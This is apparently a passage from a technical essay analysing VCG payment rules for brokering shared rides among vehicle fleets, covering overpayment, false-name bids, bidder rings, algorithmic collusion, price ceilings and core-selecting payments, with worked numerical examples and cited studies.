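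Nisan and Ronen suggest another solution, the second-chance mechanism. Participants report their costs and may also submit "appeals", which are alternative inputs for the algorithm to try. X could report its true costs and ask the broker to rerun the rule with X's two-seat price set at 5. The broker would compare the two results using the original bids, find that one costs 8 and the other 7, and choose the cheaper. An operator that has thought of a useful lie can then submit it as an appeal, so it has no reason to put it in its bid.

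All this matters mainly for auctions that cover many trips at once, since the broker can solve a single small request exactly.

### Operators that have to learn their costs

The proof assumes that each operator knows its own costs, but in practice it will have an estimate. Modest uncertainty does little harm. Suppose A's two-seat trip is equally likely to cost 6 or 10, and A cannot tell which in advance. Its average profit is the payment minus its average cost of 8, so bidding 8 is still best. But A can now lose money, because it receives 9 and either gains 3 or loses 1.

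A might also be able to learn its cost before bidding, perhaps with a more detailed route calculation. If the cost is 6, A bids 6 and gains 3. If the cost is 10, A bids 10 and earns nothing, because B and C can serve the customer for less than A and C. (A's other costs stay the same.) A's average profit rises from 1 to 1.5, and the average cost of the trip falls from 10 to 9.5, because it is now 8 half the time and 11 the other half. The calculation is therefore worth 0.5 both to A and to society, so A will pay for it exactly when it is worth doing.

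According to *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025), Bergemann and Välimäki showed in 2002 that when bidders can gather information about their own values before an auction, the VCG rule gives them the right incentive to do so and then allocates efficiently. A broker that wants the most revenue may prefer a different rule. In *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning*, Ozbek (2026) analysed a revenue-maximising seller who controls what bidders can find out, and showed that the seller can earn more by deliberately distorting the allocation than by giving the item to the bidder with the highest value after learning.

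Sometimes participants can learn their values only from experience. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, studied an auctioneer that tries different allocations, asks participants how well each one went, and gradually moves towards VCG outcomes and prices. They added up the shortfall from VCG over T rounds, separately for overall welfare, the participants and the seller, and proved that the largest of the three totals must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), even if everyone reports honestly. The average shortfall per round then shrinks no faster than T^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes at least a thousand times as many rounds.

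Their algorithm roughly matches this limit, but it is truthful and individually rational only in the long run. Participants report after every round, which gives them many more chances to manipulate the result than a single bid would, and they may accept early losses for later gains. The version of the algorithm with the stronger guarantee of truthfulness also gives participants weaker protection against losses.

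In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) ask even less of participants, who only answer a series of questions about which of two allocations they prefer. A planner estimates each participant's costs from the answers and applies the VCG rule to the estimates. With high probability, the most that anyone can gain by lying and the most that an honest participant can lose both shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves them.

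A simulation tested the method on households paid to shift their electricity use. The true cost coefficients ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 dollars per squared kilowatt-hour, and one household answered as if its coefficients were higher or lower than their true values. After 1,000 questions, overstating them by 0.2 gained the household up to 0.22 dollars when the planner paid each household its estimated cost, but only 0.01 dollars under the VCG rule. The largest gain under VCG from any of the four false answers tested was 0.03 dollars.

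These guarantees depend on costs following a known formula with a few unknown coefficients, which must stay the same over repeated rounds. An operator's cost of serving a request changes as its vehicles move and fill up, so the formula would have to include vehicle positions and existing bookings.

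## How far above cost does the customer's price rise?

The customer in the three-seat example pays 12 for a service that costs 10. To see where the extra 2 comes from, add up the payments. Operator k receives its own bid plus the saving that it brings, bₖ(x*) + (p₋ₖ − p*). Losers receive nothing and the winners' bids add up to p*, so the customer's price is

P = p* + Σₖ (p₋ₖ − p*).

A and C each save the broker 1, which gives 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. If the party stays together, A is the only winner and saves 0.5, which gives 11.5.

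*VCG Auction Mechanism Cost Expectations and Variances* (2013) proves that when several outcomes tie for the lowest cost, the total excess is the same whichever one the auctioneer picks, so the customer pays the same price. If B also asked 8 for two seats, the broker could hire either A or B alongside C, and the customer would pay 11 either way.

The excess is the sum of what each winner saves the broker compared with the cheapest allocation without that winner. If a losing operator offered nearly the same service at nearly the same price, the winner saves the broker almost nothing and earns almost nothing above its bid. Lam therefore expects the price to approach the lowest total of bids when no single bidder has a significant effect. But five winners who each save the broker 1 cost the customer 5 extra, and a party of q can have as many as q winners.

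### Paying 30 when a rival would take 10

Suppose a party of five needs seats. Five small operators can each provide one seat at a cost of 1. A rival asks 9 for one seat or 10 for all five. Everyone bids truthfully, so the broker hires the five small operators at a total cost of 5.

If one of the five winners were absent, the broker could buy its seat from the rival, for a total of 4 + 9 = 13, or have the rival carry the whole party for 10, which is cheaper. The other four winners ask 4 in total, so each winner receives 10 − 4 = 6. The customer pays 30, three times the rival's price for the whole party.

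The five operators together save the broker 5 compared with hiring the rival. But the rule credits each operator with the whole saving, because removing any one makes the other four useless. The customer therefore pays for the same saving five times. This happens because the rival charges a high price for a single seat. If it asked 2 for one seat, the broker could replace any missing operator for 2, each winner would receive 2, and the bill would be 10.

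Lam's menu of services lets the customer avoid the high price by choosing a non-splittable ride, but that ride wastes resources. Only the rival can carry all five passengers in one vehicle, so it is the only bidder in the non-splittable auction. If it asks for its cost of 10, the customer will take that ride, and the trip will cost 10 to provide instead of 5. The rival also has little reason to ask for only 10, because the customer's other choice costs at least 30.

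More competition can raise the price. *Exploring Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets* (2016) gives an example in which one power plant wins a contract and is paid 50,000 Swiss francs. Four new plants then enter, each offering 200 megawatts for free. All four win and are paid 40,000 each, so the total bill rises to 160,000.

### What happened in Lam's simulations

Lam found the opposite pattern on average in random cases with 1 to 100 operators and seat costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Prices for the splittable service fell as operators were added, and each extra passenger also added less to the price. The same effects were smaller for the non-splittable service, which Lam attributes to the customer's weaker bargaining position when the whole party needs one vehicle. The private price did not depend on party size.

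Lam used a single operator to represent a monopoly. In that case the customer pays the operator's own bid, which the simulation set to a random cost averaging 0.50 for one seat. With K competing operators, the customer pays the second-lowest cost, which averages 2/(K + 1), or 0.67 for two operators, 0.50 for three and 0.33 for five. Adding a second operator would therefore raise the average price of a single seat in this set-up. A real monopolist would charge more than its cost, so the comparison understates the benefit of competition.

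If K operators' costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the lowest cost averages 1/(K + 1) and the price of one seat averages twice that. As more operators compete, the difference between the two averages shrinks, but their ratio is the same with 5 operators as with 100.

Larger parties do little better. Lam lists the winners and payments for one random case with 100 operators. For a five-seat request, five operators each sold one seat and received 0.0623, for a total of 0.31. Most of their bids can be inferred from the payments for smaller requests, because when every winner sells one seat, each receives the lowest losing bid, and that loser wins when the party grows by one. By this inference, the five winning bids total less than 0.20, so the customer paid at least 59 per cent more than cost, even with 100 operators competing.

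Those winners also suggest that the simulated costs did not follow Lam's own model. If a second seat in the same vehicle were cheap, five passengers would be unlikely to travel in five vehicles. The cheapest operators would have sold several seats each, unless they all happened to have only one. If later seats were cheaper by a realistic amount, there would be fewer winners, and so fewer savings for the customer to pay for.

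Lam then narrowed the spread of bids, drawing each one-seat bid between 0.5 and 0.6, and the percentage excess was smaller than with the wide spread in every case. For a single seat, the average price is 3 per cent above the average cost with 5 operators and 0.2 per cent above it with 100. The narrow spread is probably closer to real trips, since nobody can drive a car across town for nearly nothing. But a half-empty vehicle that is already going the right way may have a cost far below everyone else's, and its operator would collect the difference.

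### Operators that nobody can replace

Like the payment rule, the price formula fails when one of the winners is indispensable. Lam's counts of unmet requests suggest that this happened in his simulations even with several bidders.

With one operator, 0, 19, 44, 65 and 87 of 100 requests for one to five seats went unmet. That is close to the 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 one would expect if the number of free seats is equally likely to be anything from one to five. With five or more operators, only private requests and non-splittable requests for three or more seats still failed. The non-splittable counts are harder to explain:

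| Operators | Seats requested | Unmet requests out of 100 | Chance that no vehicle has room | Chance that fewer than two have room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 4 | 34 | 8% | 34% |
| 5 | 5 | 74 | 33% | 74% |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 5 | 32 | 11% | 38% |

Private requests failed as often as five-seat ones, as expected, and no requests failed with 30 or more operators. Lam defines an unmet request as one for which no operator has a suitable vehicle, but the counts fit the last column much better. The VCG rule needs two qualified bidders, so the simulation probably discarded requests with only one. That would also explain the surprisingly high number of private failures with five operators. The 6 in the fourth row is probably a misprint repeated from the first row.

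If this inference is right, about 41 of the 74 failures were requests that only one operator could have served, so more requests failed for lack of a second bidder than for lack of a vehicle.

*Beyond VCG*, by Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, notes that such an operator "can dictate an arbitrary price" and confines its analysis to cases without one. A broker cannot exclude these cases, which can arise in a suburb at three in the morning. It can turn the customer away, pay whatever the operator asks and give up truthful bidding, or set a price limit in advance.

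### What a ceiling does

In a procurement auction, a reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. The broker can treat a reserve price r for the whole trip as an extra bidder who always bids r. If the lowest total is above r, the broker drops the request. Otherwise, it uses r in place of p₋ₖ whenever r is smaller or p₋ₖ does not exist. Truthful bidding remains the best policy as long as the broker sets r without looking at the bids.

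With a ceiling of r, a lone operator receives r. A ceiling can also make a trip possible. North's customer valued the trip at 9 but stayed at home because the price was 10. With a ceiling of 9, North receives 9 and the trip goes ahead.

With several winners, the customer can pay more than the ceiling, because it limits the cost of the alternative and not the total bill. In the five-operator example, a ceiling of 8 gives each winner 8 − 4 = 4, so the customer still pays 20. The broker would have to set the ceiling at 6 to bring the bill down to 10. A real alternative for single seats would do more to limit the bill. If a taxi firm had agreed to take any one passenger for 2, no winner could receive more than 2 a seat.

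A price ceiling below what a trip is worth to the customer prevents some worthwhile trips. Suppose a trip is worth 1 to the customer and the only operator's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a ceiling of 1, the trip always takes place, the customer pays 1, and the operator gets all of the average welfare of 0.5. With a ceiling of 0.5, the customer pays half as much but travels only half the time. The customer's average gain rises from 0 to 0.25, while average welfare falls to 0.375.

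*Vickrey Auctions with Reserve Pricing* (2004) describes an auction in which a seller of many units can hold back part of the quantity, depending on the bids, instead of refusing the sale outright. Bidders still have reason to bid truthfully. A ride broker would have to refuse a party of three entirely, because the party has no use for two seats.

Governments routinely set price ceilings in auctions that pay winners their bids. According to *At What Cost?* (Palazzotto and Cristi, 2026), European authorities may reject any tender above a budget fixed beforehand. Japan's national government keeps the maximum price of its construction contracts secret, and if every bid exceeds it, the suppliers bid again. A second round would be risky under the VCG rule, because a lone operator that expects the broker to raise the ceiling has a reason to hold out.

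Palazzotto and Cristi also show that paying winners their bids does not always prevent high prices. Without a price ceiling, such an auction has equilibria in which all suppliers bid at random from a very high range. Their costs then hardly affect who wins, so North and South would each get the trip about half the time, at an average cost of about 8.5 instead of 7, and the price would have no upper limit. These equilibria require a buyer who will pay any price, which few passengers would, but they make the VCG rule's prices look less excessive by comparison.

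### How much overpayment is unavoidable?

Computer scientists call a payment rule frugal if it does not overpay by much. The question arose for networks, where a buyer needs a path between two points and a different owner controls each link. Archer and Tardos observed in *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002) that VCG can pay many times the cost of the cheapest path even when another path costs barely more. If the cheapest path has 50 links and a separate path costs 10 per cent more, the price formula gives a total payment of 1 + 50 × 0.1 = 6 times the cost. A ride request is a mild case because it never has more winners than seats.

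Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz proved in *Frugality in Path Auctions* that every truthful rule can overpay about half as badly as VCG. Their argument can be illustrated with two teams of five, Red and Blue, where the buyer needs one complete team.

1. Start with both teams asking the same total, L. In each team, let one member raise its bid by a small amount e. There are five ways to do this in each team, so there are 25 possible contests.
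2. The rule must pick a winner in each contest. The 25 defeats fall on only ten versions of a team (five Red, five Blue), so some version loses at least three times. Say it is a Blue one, and it loses to Red teams in which Ann, Bob or Cy has raised its bid.
3. Now let all the Red members bid their original amounts against that Blue team. Red still wins, because under a truthful rule a lower bid never turns a winner into a loser.
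4. Ann, Bob and Cy could each have asked e more and still won. A truthful rule pays each winner the highest bid with which it would have won, so the three of them collect at least 3e extra.

The buyer pays at least L + 3e, although Blue would have done the job for L + e. Under VCG, the buyer would pay L + 5e.

This result applies less well to rides. It requires two teams of several members each, and it offers little information about five small operators competing against one large rival. Seats are also interchangeable, so a broker that loses a Red seat can often buy a Blue one without replacing the whole team.

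Karlin and colleagues measure that difference by comparing a rule's payments with a benchmark. The benchmark is roughly the least that the cheapest team would collect if each member were paid its bid and had raised that bid as far as it could without being displaced. The frugality ratio is the largest possible value of the payment divided by this benchmark. For VCG, it equals 1 exactly when the possible teams form a matroid in which nobody is indispensable. In a matroid, the members of any two teams can be paired so that each member of one can be replaced by its match in the other.

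Seats that operators sell one at a time have this structure. In Lam's printed case, the five winners would have raised their bids to 0.0623 even if he had paid them what they bid, so VCG's 59 per cent excess over cost was no worse than the benchmark. VCG does worse than the benchmark when the rival offers its package of five. The small operators could then raise their bids only until the total reached 10, but VCG pays them 30, three times as much.

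### School meals in Chile

The best field evidence on how often this matters comes from Chile, which uses combinatorial auctions to buy meals for about 2.5 million schoolchildren a day. Catering firms bid on packages of territories, and the winners are paid what they bid. *Design and Evaluation of Procurement Combinatorial Auctions* (Kim, 2014), a dissertation that grew out of work with Marcelo Olivares and Gabriel Weintraub, estimated the firms' costs from those bids and calculated what the government would have paid under VCG.

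| Auction | Paying winners their bids | VCG, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | US$70.5 million a year | US$70.3 million a year |
| 2005 | US$53.4 million a year | US$53.5 million a year |

The close match was surprising because the firms saved up to about 5 per cent by serving several territories together, and theorists had warned that VCG could be expensive in such cases. Kim also checked whether some group of firms could have offered the government a better deal while keeping their VCG profits, as the rival could in the five-operator example. The nearest payments that would prevent this differed from the VCG total by 0.1 per cent in 2003 and by less than 0.03 per cent in 2005.

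Kim's explanation is that most firms bid on every territory and on many packages, so the government could replace any winner at little extra cost. Having many bidders is not enough by itself. Kim proves that if everyone bids on every package, and nobody asks more for a package than for its parts, the VCG bill cannot exceed the sum of the second-lowest bids on the single items. If each of the five small operators had five free seats at 1 each, this limit would be 5, and the customer would pay 5 instead of 30.

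The Chilean figures are estimates of an auction that never took place. They rely on a model of how firms set their margins and on extrapolated costs for packages that firms did not bid on. They also assume that the same firms would have taken part and bid truthfully. Still, a fleet auction in a city centre at noon, when dozens of nearly empty vehicles are within a few minutes of the customer, could resemble the Chilean one. At rush hour, when most vehicles have a single seat left, it would look more like the five-operator example.

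## How can operators still gain by misreporting?

The proof that truthful bidding is an operator's best strategy considers one operator in one auction, and it assumes that the operator bids under one name and makes no arrangements with its rivals. Lam's rules violate some of these conditions and do not ensure the others.

### Steering the customer between services

An operator can profit from a false bid that changes which service the customer picks from the broker's menu. With truthful bids, the customer in the running example picks the single vehicle at 11.5 over the splittable ride at 12, so A earns 0.5 instead of the 1 it would earn from the splittable ride. A can get the customer to switch by asking 13 for three seats, which makes the single vehicle more expensive.

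It can also make the splittable ride cheaper, by raising its two-seat bid from 8 to 8.9. A and C are still the cheapest combination, at 10.9, and A still receives 9. But C now receives 11 − 8.9 = 2.1 instead of 3, so the splittable price drops to 11.1 and the customer switches. These are A's results with a customer who takes whichever ride is cheaper:

| A's false bid | Splittable price | One-vehicle price | Customer takes | Cost of the trip | A's profit |
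|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 11.5 | One vehicle | 11 | 0.5 |
| 8.9 for two seats | 11.1 | 11.5 | Splittable | 10 | 1 |
| 9.5 for two seats | 11 | 11.5 | Splittable | 11 | 0 |
| 13 for three seats | 12.5 | 13 | Splittable | 10 | 1 |

When A asks 8.9, the customer saves 0.4, C gains 0.1 and A gains 0.5, so nobody loses. These gains add up to the 1 saved on the cost of the trip. The misreport corrects a fault in the menu's prices, which had led the customer to choose the trip that cost more to provide. If A instead asks 13 for three seats, it earns the same profit, but the customer pays 1 more than with truthful bids.

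A needs better information to tell the harmless lie. Its two-seat bid has to land between 8.5 and 9, because a lower bid leaves the splittable price above 11.5 and a higher one loses A the job. For the other lie, any three-seat bid above 12.5 works. But if the customer turns out to insist on a single vehicle, A keeps its 0.5 after the harmless lie and loses it after the other. An operator facing an unfamiliar request would probably not bother with either lie. One that bids on the same few routes all day could learn roughly what the limits are.

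In Lam's simulations, the customer's total never fell when he raised the bids of a random 10, 20 or 50 per cent of bidders by 10 to 30 per cent, but A's bid of 8.9 shows that it can fall. In the splittable case that he reports in detail, every winner sells one seat at the same price, so a winner that raises its bid either changes nothing or pushes the price up.

One way to fix this is to have the customer choose the service before bidding starts. Only one auction then counts, and the proof applies to it. But the customer has to choose without seeing prices, and Lam wanted the menu so that people could, for instance, take a private vehicle when it costs little more than a shared one. The broker could publish price forecasts based on past auctions, but operators would then have a reason to distort their bids to influence later forecasts.

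Alternatively, the customer could tell the broker in advance how much extra a single vehicle is worth, say 0.5. The broker then runs one auction over all the outcomes and subtracts 0.5 from the total of any that keeps the party together. A and C win with a total of 10, against 11 − 0.5 = 10.5 for A alone. A receives 9 and C receives 10.5 − 8 = 2.5, so the price is 11.5. A would now lose by bidding 8.9, because it would carry all three passengers and earn 0.5 instead of 1. This looks like the better repair, but the customer could gain by overstating the value of a single vehicle. Claiming that it is worth 0.9 extra would cut C's payment to 2.1.

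### One fleet, two bidders

Suppose a customer wants two seats. Operator G asks 9 for one seat or 10 for two. Operator S has two vehicles with one free seat each, and each seat costs it 4. If S enters as one bidder and asks 8 for the pair, it wins and is paid 10, G's price for two seats. If S instead enters each vehicle as a separate bidder asking 4, both win. If either bidder were absent, the broker's cheapest option would be to have G carry both passengers for 10. Each bidder is therefore paid that 10 minus the other bidder's price, or 10 − 4 = 6, and S collects 12 in total.

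A second name can also win S a trip that it should lose. Suppose each of its seats costs 5.5, so the trip costs S 11 and G only 10. If S enters under two names and each asks 1 for its seat, each receives 10 − 1 = 9, and S collects 18 for a trip that costs it 11. With honest bids, G would have won and the customer would have paid it 11. If S underbid G under a single name, it would receive 10 however low its bid, and lose 1.

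Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, analysed bidding under several names in auctions that sell goods. In one of their examples, a buyer values each of two goods at 7, and a rival would pay 12 for the pair. The buyer wins both goods either way, but pays 12 under one name and only 10 under two, 5 for each good. They had internet auctions in mind, where a new identity requires only an email address. A broker for driverless vehicles is better placed to prevent this because it can insist on knowing who owns every vehicle.

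Lam's system gives a fleet one virtual operator for each vehicle it offers, so S would get the second identity without cheating. Lam expects this to be unusual and notes that an operator never needs more virtual operators than a vehicle has seats, which is five. The bill could still be up to five times what a rival asks for the whole trip.

The broker could close this gap by treating all of an operator's vehicles as one bidder. S would submit a single price list, 4 for one seat and 8 for two, choose which vehicles to send, and receive 10. Hidden ties between companies are harder to deal with. Day and Milgrom (2007) point out in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* that several of the largest bidders in the US radio spectrum auctions, including AT&T and T-Mobile, have at times had contracts with or financial interests in more than one bidding entity.

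A cleverer payment rule cannot solve the problem without giving something up. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can both always choose the efficient outcome and leave bidders with nothing to gain from extra names. Their argument carries over to rides, with G as before:

1. X and Y are separate operators with one seat each, at a cost of 1. An efficient broker hires them, and it would still hire X at any cost below 9, because X and Y together would still beat G's 10. If X's cost were 8.99, it would have to receive at least 8.99. An X with a cost of 1 must then receive as much, or it would claim to have the higher cost. The same goes for Y, so the two collect about 18.
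2. Now S owns both seats, again at a cost of 1 each. The broker has to pay S about 18 as well, or S would pose as X and Y.
3. Finally, let S's seats cost 5.5 each. G should get the trip and S should get nothing. But S can report a cost of 1 per seat, collect 18 and keep 7.

Yokoo and colleagues show that bidders never gain by using false names under the VCG rule if a new group of bidders always adds less value when more bidders are already present. This condition holds when a seller offers identical units and no buyer values an extra unit more than the one before. For rides, the equivalent condition is that each additional seat costs an operator at least as much as the last, which is the opposite of what Lam assumes.

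*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* limits the condition to the cheater's rivals, taken together. In the example, S's gain depends on G's prices. If G asked 5 for each seat instead of 9 for the first and 1 for the second, S's two names would receive 5 each, the same total of 10 that S gets under one name.

Each additional passenger usually adds less to an operator's costs than the last, so the broker might prefer an auction that is proof against false names, even if it sometimes picks the wrong operator. In the non-splittable auction, a single winner receives the second-lowest bid, and an extra bid from the winner can only lower that payment. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a less restrictive false-name-proof auction, which created more welfare in simulations than always selling the goods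 as one bundle.

*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any auction immune to false names can yield as little as 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare with m items, or a third with five items. It also cites a reasonable welfare guarantee for plain VCG with false names if bidders know each other's values and settle on definite bids that none would gain by changing. Tolerating some false-name bidding may therefore lose less welfare than ruling it out.

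The menu also gives the customer some protection. In the three-seat example, A could present its one vehicle as two bidders that each ask 3 for a seat. Each would receive 6 in the splittable auction, so A would get 12 instead of 9. But the splittable price would rise to 17.5, and the customer would take the single vehicle for 11.5. The menu protects the customer this way only when at least two operators can carry the whole party. When G is the only one, it can ask for almost anything up to S's 18.

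### Rings of bidders

Bidders who coordinate their bids and share the proceeds form a ring. Lam's check on overbidding shows how one could work. In the four-seat case, all four winners raised their bids by 20 per cent. Operator 41 then replaced operator 60, the price per seat rose from 0.0524 to 0.0577, and the customer paid 0.2310 instead of 0.2097. Lam called the remaining winners' gain an illusion, but a ring would benefit from it.

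The printed payments are enough to work out what the four gained together. For a three-seat request, each winner received the lowest losing bid, which was operator 60's bid of 0.0481. Adding 20 per cent gives 0.0577, exactly the new price. So operator 60 priced itself out and set the price for the other three. It gave up a profit of 0.0043 while they gained 0.0053 each, so the ring was about 0.0116 better off after compensating it.

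The ring would have gained more if operator 60 had not bid at all. The price would then have been the next losing bid, 0.0623, and the ring's gain about 0.0254. The customer would have paid 19 per cent more than with honest bids.

The table's results for 50 per cent increases are less useful because they match auctions in which the overbidders did not take part. For a two-seat request, the overbidders 69 and 82 would be asking at most 0.0443 each, yet operator 60 wins a seat asking 0.0481.

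Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, prove that when a VCG auction sells identical items and each bidder wants only one, every member of a ring should either bid truthfully or bid zero, which in a tender means staying out. The ring never wins more items than it would have by bidding truthfully, and it never leaves outsiders worse off. Operator 41 would indeed have gained 0.0099 if operator 60 had stayed out.

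They also show that recruiting one new honest bidder for each ring member brings average welfare back to at least the level of an honest auction, if all bidders' values come from the same distribution. The customer may still pay more, because the result covers welfare and not payments.

Rings can do more harm when an outsider sells seats as a package, because they can then win trips they should lose. If S in the two-seat example were two separate companies, X and Y, each with one seat at a cost of 5.5, they could both ask 1 and take the trip from G. Each would receive 9, a profit of 3.5.

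A company that underbids alone loses money. If only X drops its bid to 1, the pair still wins, but X receives 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, which is 1 less than its cost, while Y collects 9. Once both bid low, neither has a reason to break the agreement. X receives 9 whether it bids 1 or its true cost of 5.5, and it would earn nothing if it lost. The usual problem for cartels, members undercutting the agreed price, does not arise here because the agreement is to bid low.

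*Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (Conitzer, 2006) gives the general version. Two bidders each ask N for a whole list of m items. Then m newcomers each ask nothing for a different item, and the VCG rule pays each newcomer N, which raises the buyer's bill from N to m × N. If winners received their own bids and everyone knew everyone's costs, the buyer would pay at most N in any equilibrium where bidders do not randomise. *Revenue Failures and Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions and Exchanges with VCG Payments* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) finds the same contrast between the two payment rules in several types of auction.

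Conitzer also works out when a ring can achieve this. If the outsiders would charge N for the whole job, the members can collect N each exactly when they can divide the job so that the outsiders would charge at least N for each member's share alone. G's prices of 9 for one seat and 10 for two nearly meet this condition, and so would those of any operator whose main expense is sending the vehicle.

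The agreement holds without enforcement only if no member can save more by dropping part of its share than the outsiders would charge for that part. X meets this condition because dropping its seat would save 5.5, and G would charge 9 for it.

Finding such a division is NP-complete in general, even for two colluders, and Conitzer notes that this difficulty might deter some rings. It will not deter fleets, because two operators can split a party of five in only four ways.

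Kudva and colleagues propose an auction that takes evidence of collusion into account. Software labels each bidder as trusted or as a suspected colluder. The auctioneer computes one price from the bids of trusted bidders who will not win, offers the items to the other trusted bidders at that price, and then offers whatever is left to the suspects at the same price. If the labels are right, neither a single bidder nor the ring can gain by lying. If the labels are sometimes wrong, missing a colluder is better than accusing an honest bidder.

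The scheme needs enough honest bidders to set a price, and a city with three fleets may not have them. It is also designed for bidders who each want one item, so it does not cover G's package prices.

### The same few bidders, all day long

Fleets in one city would meet in thousands of auctions a day, which makes it easier to take turns winning. Suppose a trip costs North 7 and South 10, and the broker has set a ceiling of 15. The fleets agree that on odd-numbered trips North asks 0 and South asks 15, and on even-numbered trips they swap. The customer pays 15 per trip instead of the 10 they would pay if both bid honestly. Over two trips, North earns 8 instead of 6, and South earns 5 instead of nothing.

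South could win North's trips only by asking less than 0, so it has no way to cheat. If the broker paid winners their own bids, North would have to ask 15, and South could undercut it with 14.9. The ring would then need a threat of retaliation. Under the VCG rule it needs no such threat, and each winner can also tell from its payment whether its partner kept the agreement.

Bidding software might arrive at something similar without anyone planning it. The best-known experiment is by Calvano and three colleagues (2020), and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) builds on it. Two simulated sellers repeatedly set prices using Q-learning, a method that estimates how profitable each price is in each situation and usually picks the best. Learning only from their own past profits, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one undercut the other, the other retaliated for a while,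 and then both returned to the high price.

A later paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports that the collusion depends on details of the algorithm and disappears if the programs try enough different prices. It also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), prices stay at whatever level they have reached when experimentation ends.

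In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), learning programs that control both prices and advertising bids end up setting lower prices than full competition would produce. Nearly all of these experiments have two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that both theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder with more firms.

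Most of this evidence comes from sellers who post prices, and it may not carry over to VCG auctions. In a VCG auction, bidding truthfully is always at least as good as any alternative, so a program that discards every bid that another bid always matches or beats would end up bidding its true cost. The title of *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) suggests a similar conclusion.

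If South's program learns only from its own profits, it may never learn to prefer asking 10 to asking 15, because South earns nothing either way as long as North bids 7. If South's losing bids drift up to 15, North receives 15, and nothing in either program's experience pushes the price back down. *Learning to Charge More* shows that sellers who keep to a high price, with no threat behind it, are in equilibrium only if that price is already an equilibrium of a single round. This condition is easy to meet in a VCG auction, since a high losing bid from South and a truthful bid from North are such an equilibrium.

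The number of competing fleets probably matters as well. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) attributes higher prices to agents meeting the same rivals repeatedly. A broker with dozens of fleets could vary which ones it invites to each auction, so that the same rivals met less often. With only three fleets, it would lose more from the missing bids than it gained from varying the invitations.

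The law is of limited help against software that colludes on its own. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) explains that current legal doctrine relies heavily on overt communication between firms, but learning programs can coordinate without it. It also describes proposals to audit pricing software with statistical tests that need only the data from its normal operation. The broker already has the data for such a test, since it receives every losing bid and could compare each one with what the same operator asked for similar trips it won.

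## Can a different payment rule lower the price without losing truthful bids?

In the three-seat example, the customer pays 12 under the VCG rule, although B, who gets no work, would have carried all three passengers for 11.5. The customer and B would both be better off agreeing on 11.75. A different payment rule can prevent such side deals and lower the customer's price, but it gives operators a reason to bid above their costs.

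### Prices that no side deal can beat

The core is the set of outcomes that no group of customer and operators could improve on by dealing among themselves. Any such deal has to include the customer, who would drop some of the winners and fill their seats another way. In the example, that puts three limits on what A and C can receive:

- If the customer drops A, B will take A's two passengers for 9, so A can receive at most 9.
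- If the customer drops C, A will take a third passenger for an extra 3, so C can receive at most 3.
- If the customer drops both, B will carry everyone for 11.5, so A and C can receive at most 11.5 together.

A must also receive at least its cost of 8, and C at least its cost of 2. The trip must also be worth its price to the customer. Total prices in the core therefore range from 10 to 11.5. The VCG payments of 9 and 3 cover both costs, but their total of 12 is 0.5 above the core's upper limit.

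A group of winners can receive at most the lowest total for filling the request without them, minus what the remaining winners ask. The VCG rule pays each winner the limit for that winner alone and does not limit what larger groups receive together. *Exploring Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets* shows that only groups of winners need checking. A five-seat request has at most five winners, so there are at most 31 groups to check.

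Ausubel and Milgrom prove that no core outcome gives a bidder more than its VCG profit, so when the VCG payments lie outside the core, the VCG price is higher than every core price. They also prove that the VCG outcome is in the core for every possible set of participants exactly when the amount each operator saves the customer never grows as other operators join. C breaks this condition. Its seat saves 0.5 when only B is present, cutting the cost from 11.5 to 11, but saves 1 when A is also present, cutting the cost from 11 to 10.

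When seats are identical, operators always meet the condition if each extra seat costs them at least as much as the one before. This cost pattern also protects against bids made under false names. Lam's cheaper extra seats do not always put the payments outside the core, though. If B asked 12 for three seats, the payments of 9 and 3 would be in the core.

*Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) describes a stage of a 2016–17 US spectrum auction in which T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular won blocks they had bid 12.2 million dollars for and, under the VCG rule, paid nothing. Dish Network had bid about 237,000 dollars for one of those blocks, so the government and Dish would both have gained if the government had sold it to Dish privately.

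### More bidders, higher price

Suppose a customer wants two seats, and G and H each ask 9 for one seat or 10 for two. One of them wins and receives 10, the other's asking price for two seats. Then X and Y arrive, each offering one seat at a cost of 4. The cost of the trip falls from 10 to 8, but X and Y each receive 6, as S's two identities did against G, so the price rises from 10 to 12.

The customer would save 2 if the broker disqualified Y. A lower bid can raise the price just as a new bidder can. If Y had asked 7, either G or H would have won the trip at a price of 10, so Y's price cut from 7 to 4 costs the customer 2. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that new bidders never raise the price when the goods are substitutes for every bidder. Core payments to X and Y could total at most 10, since G would do the whole job for that.

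### Choosing payments from the core

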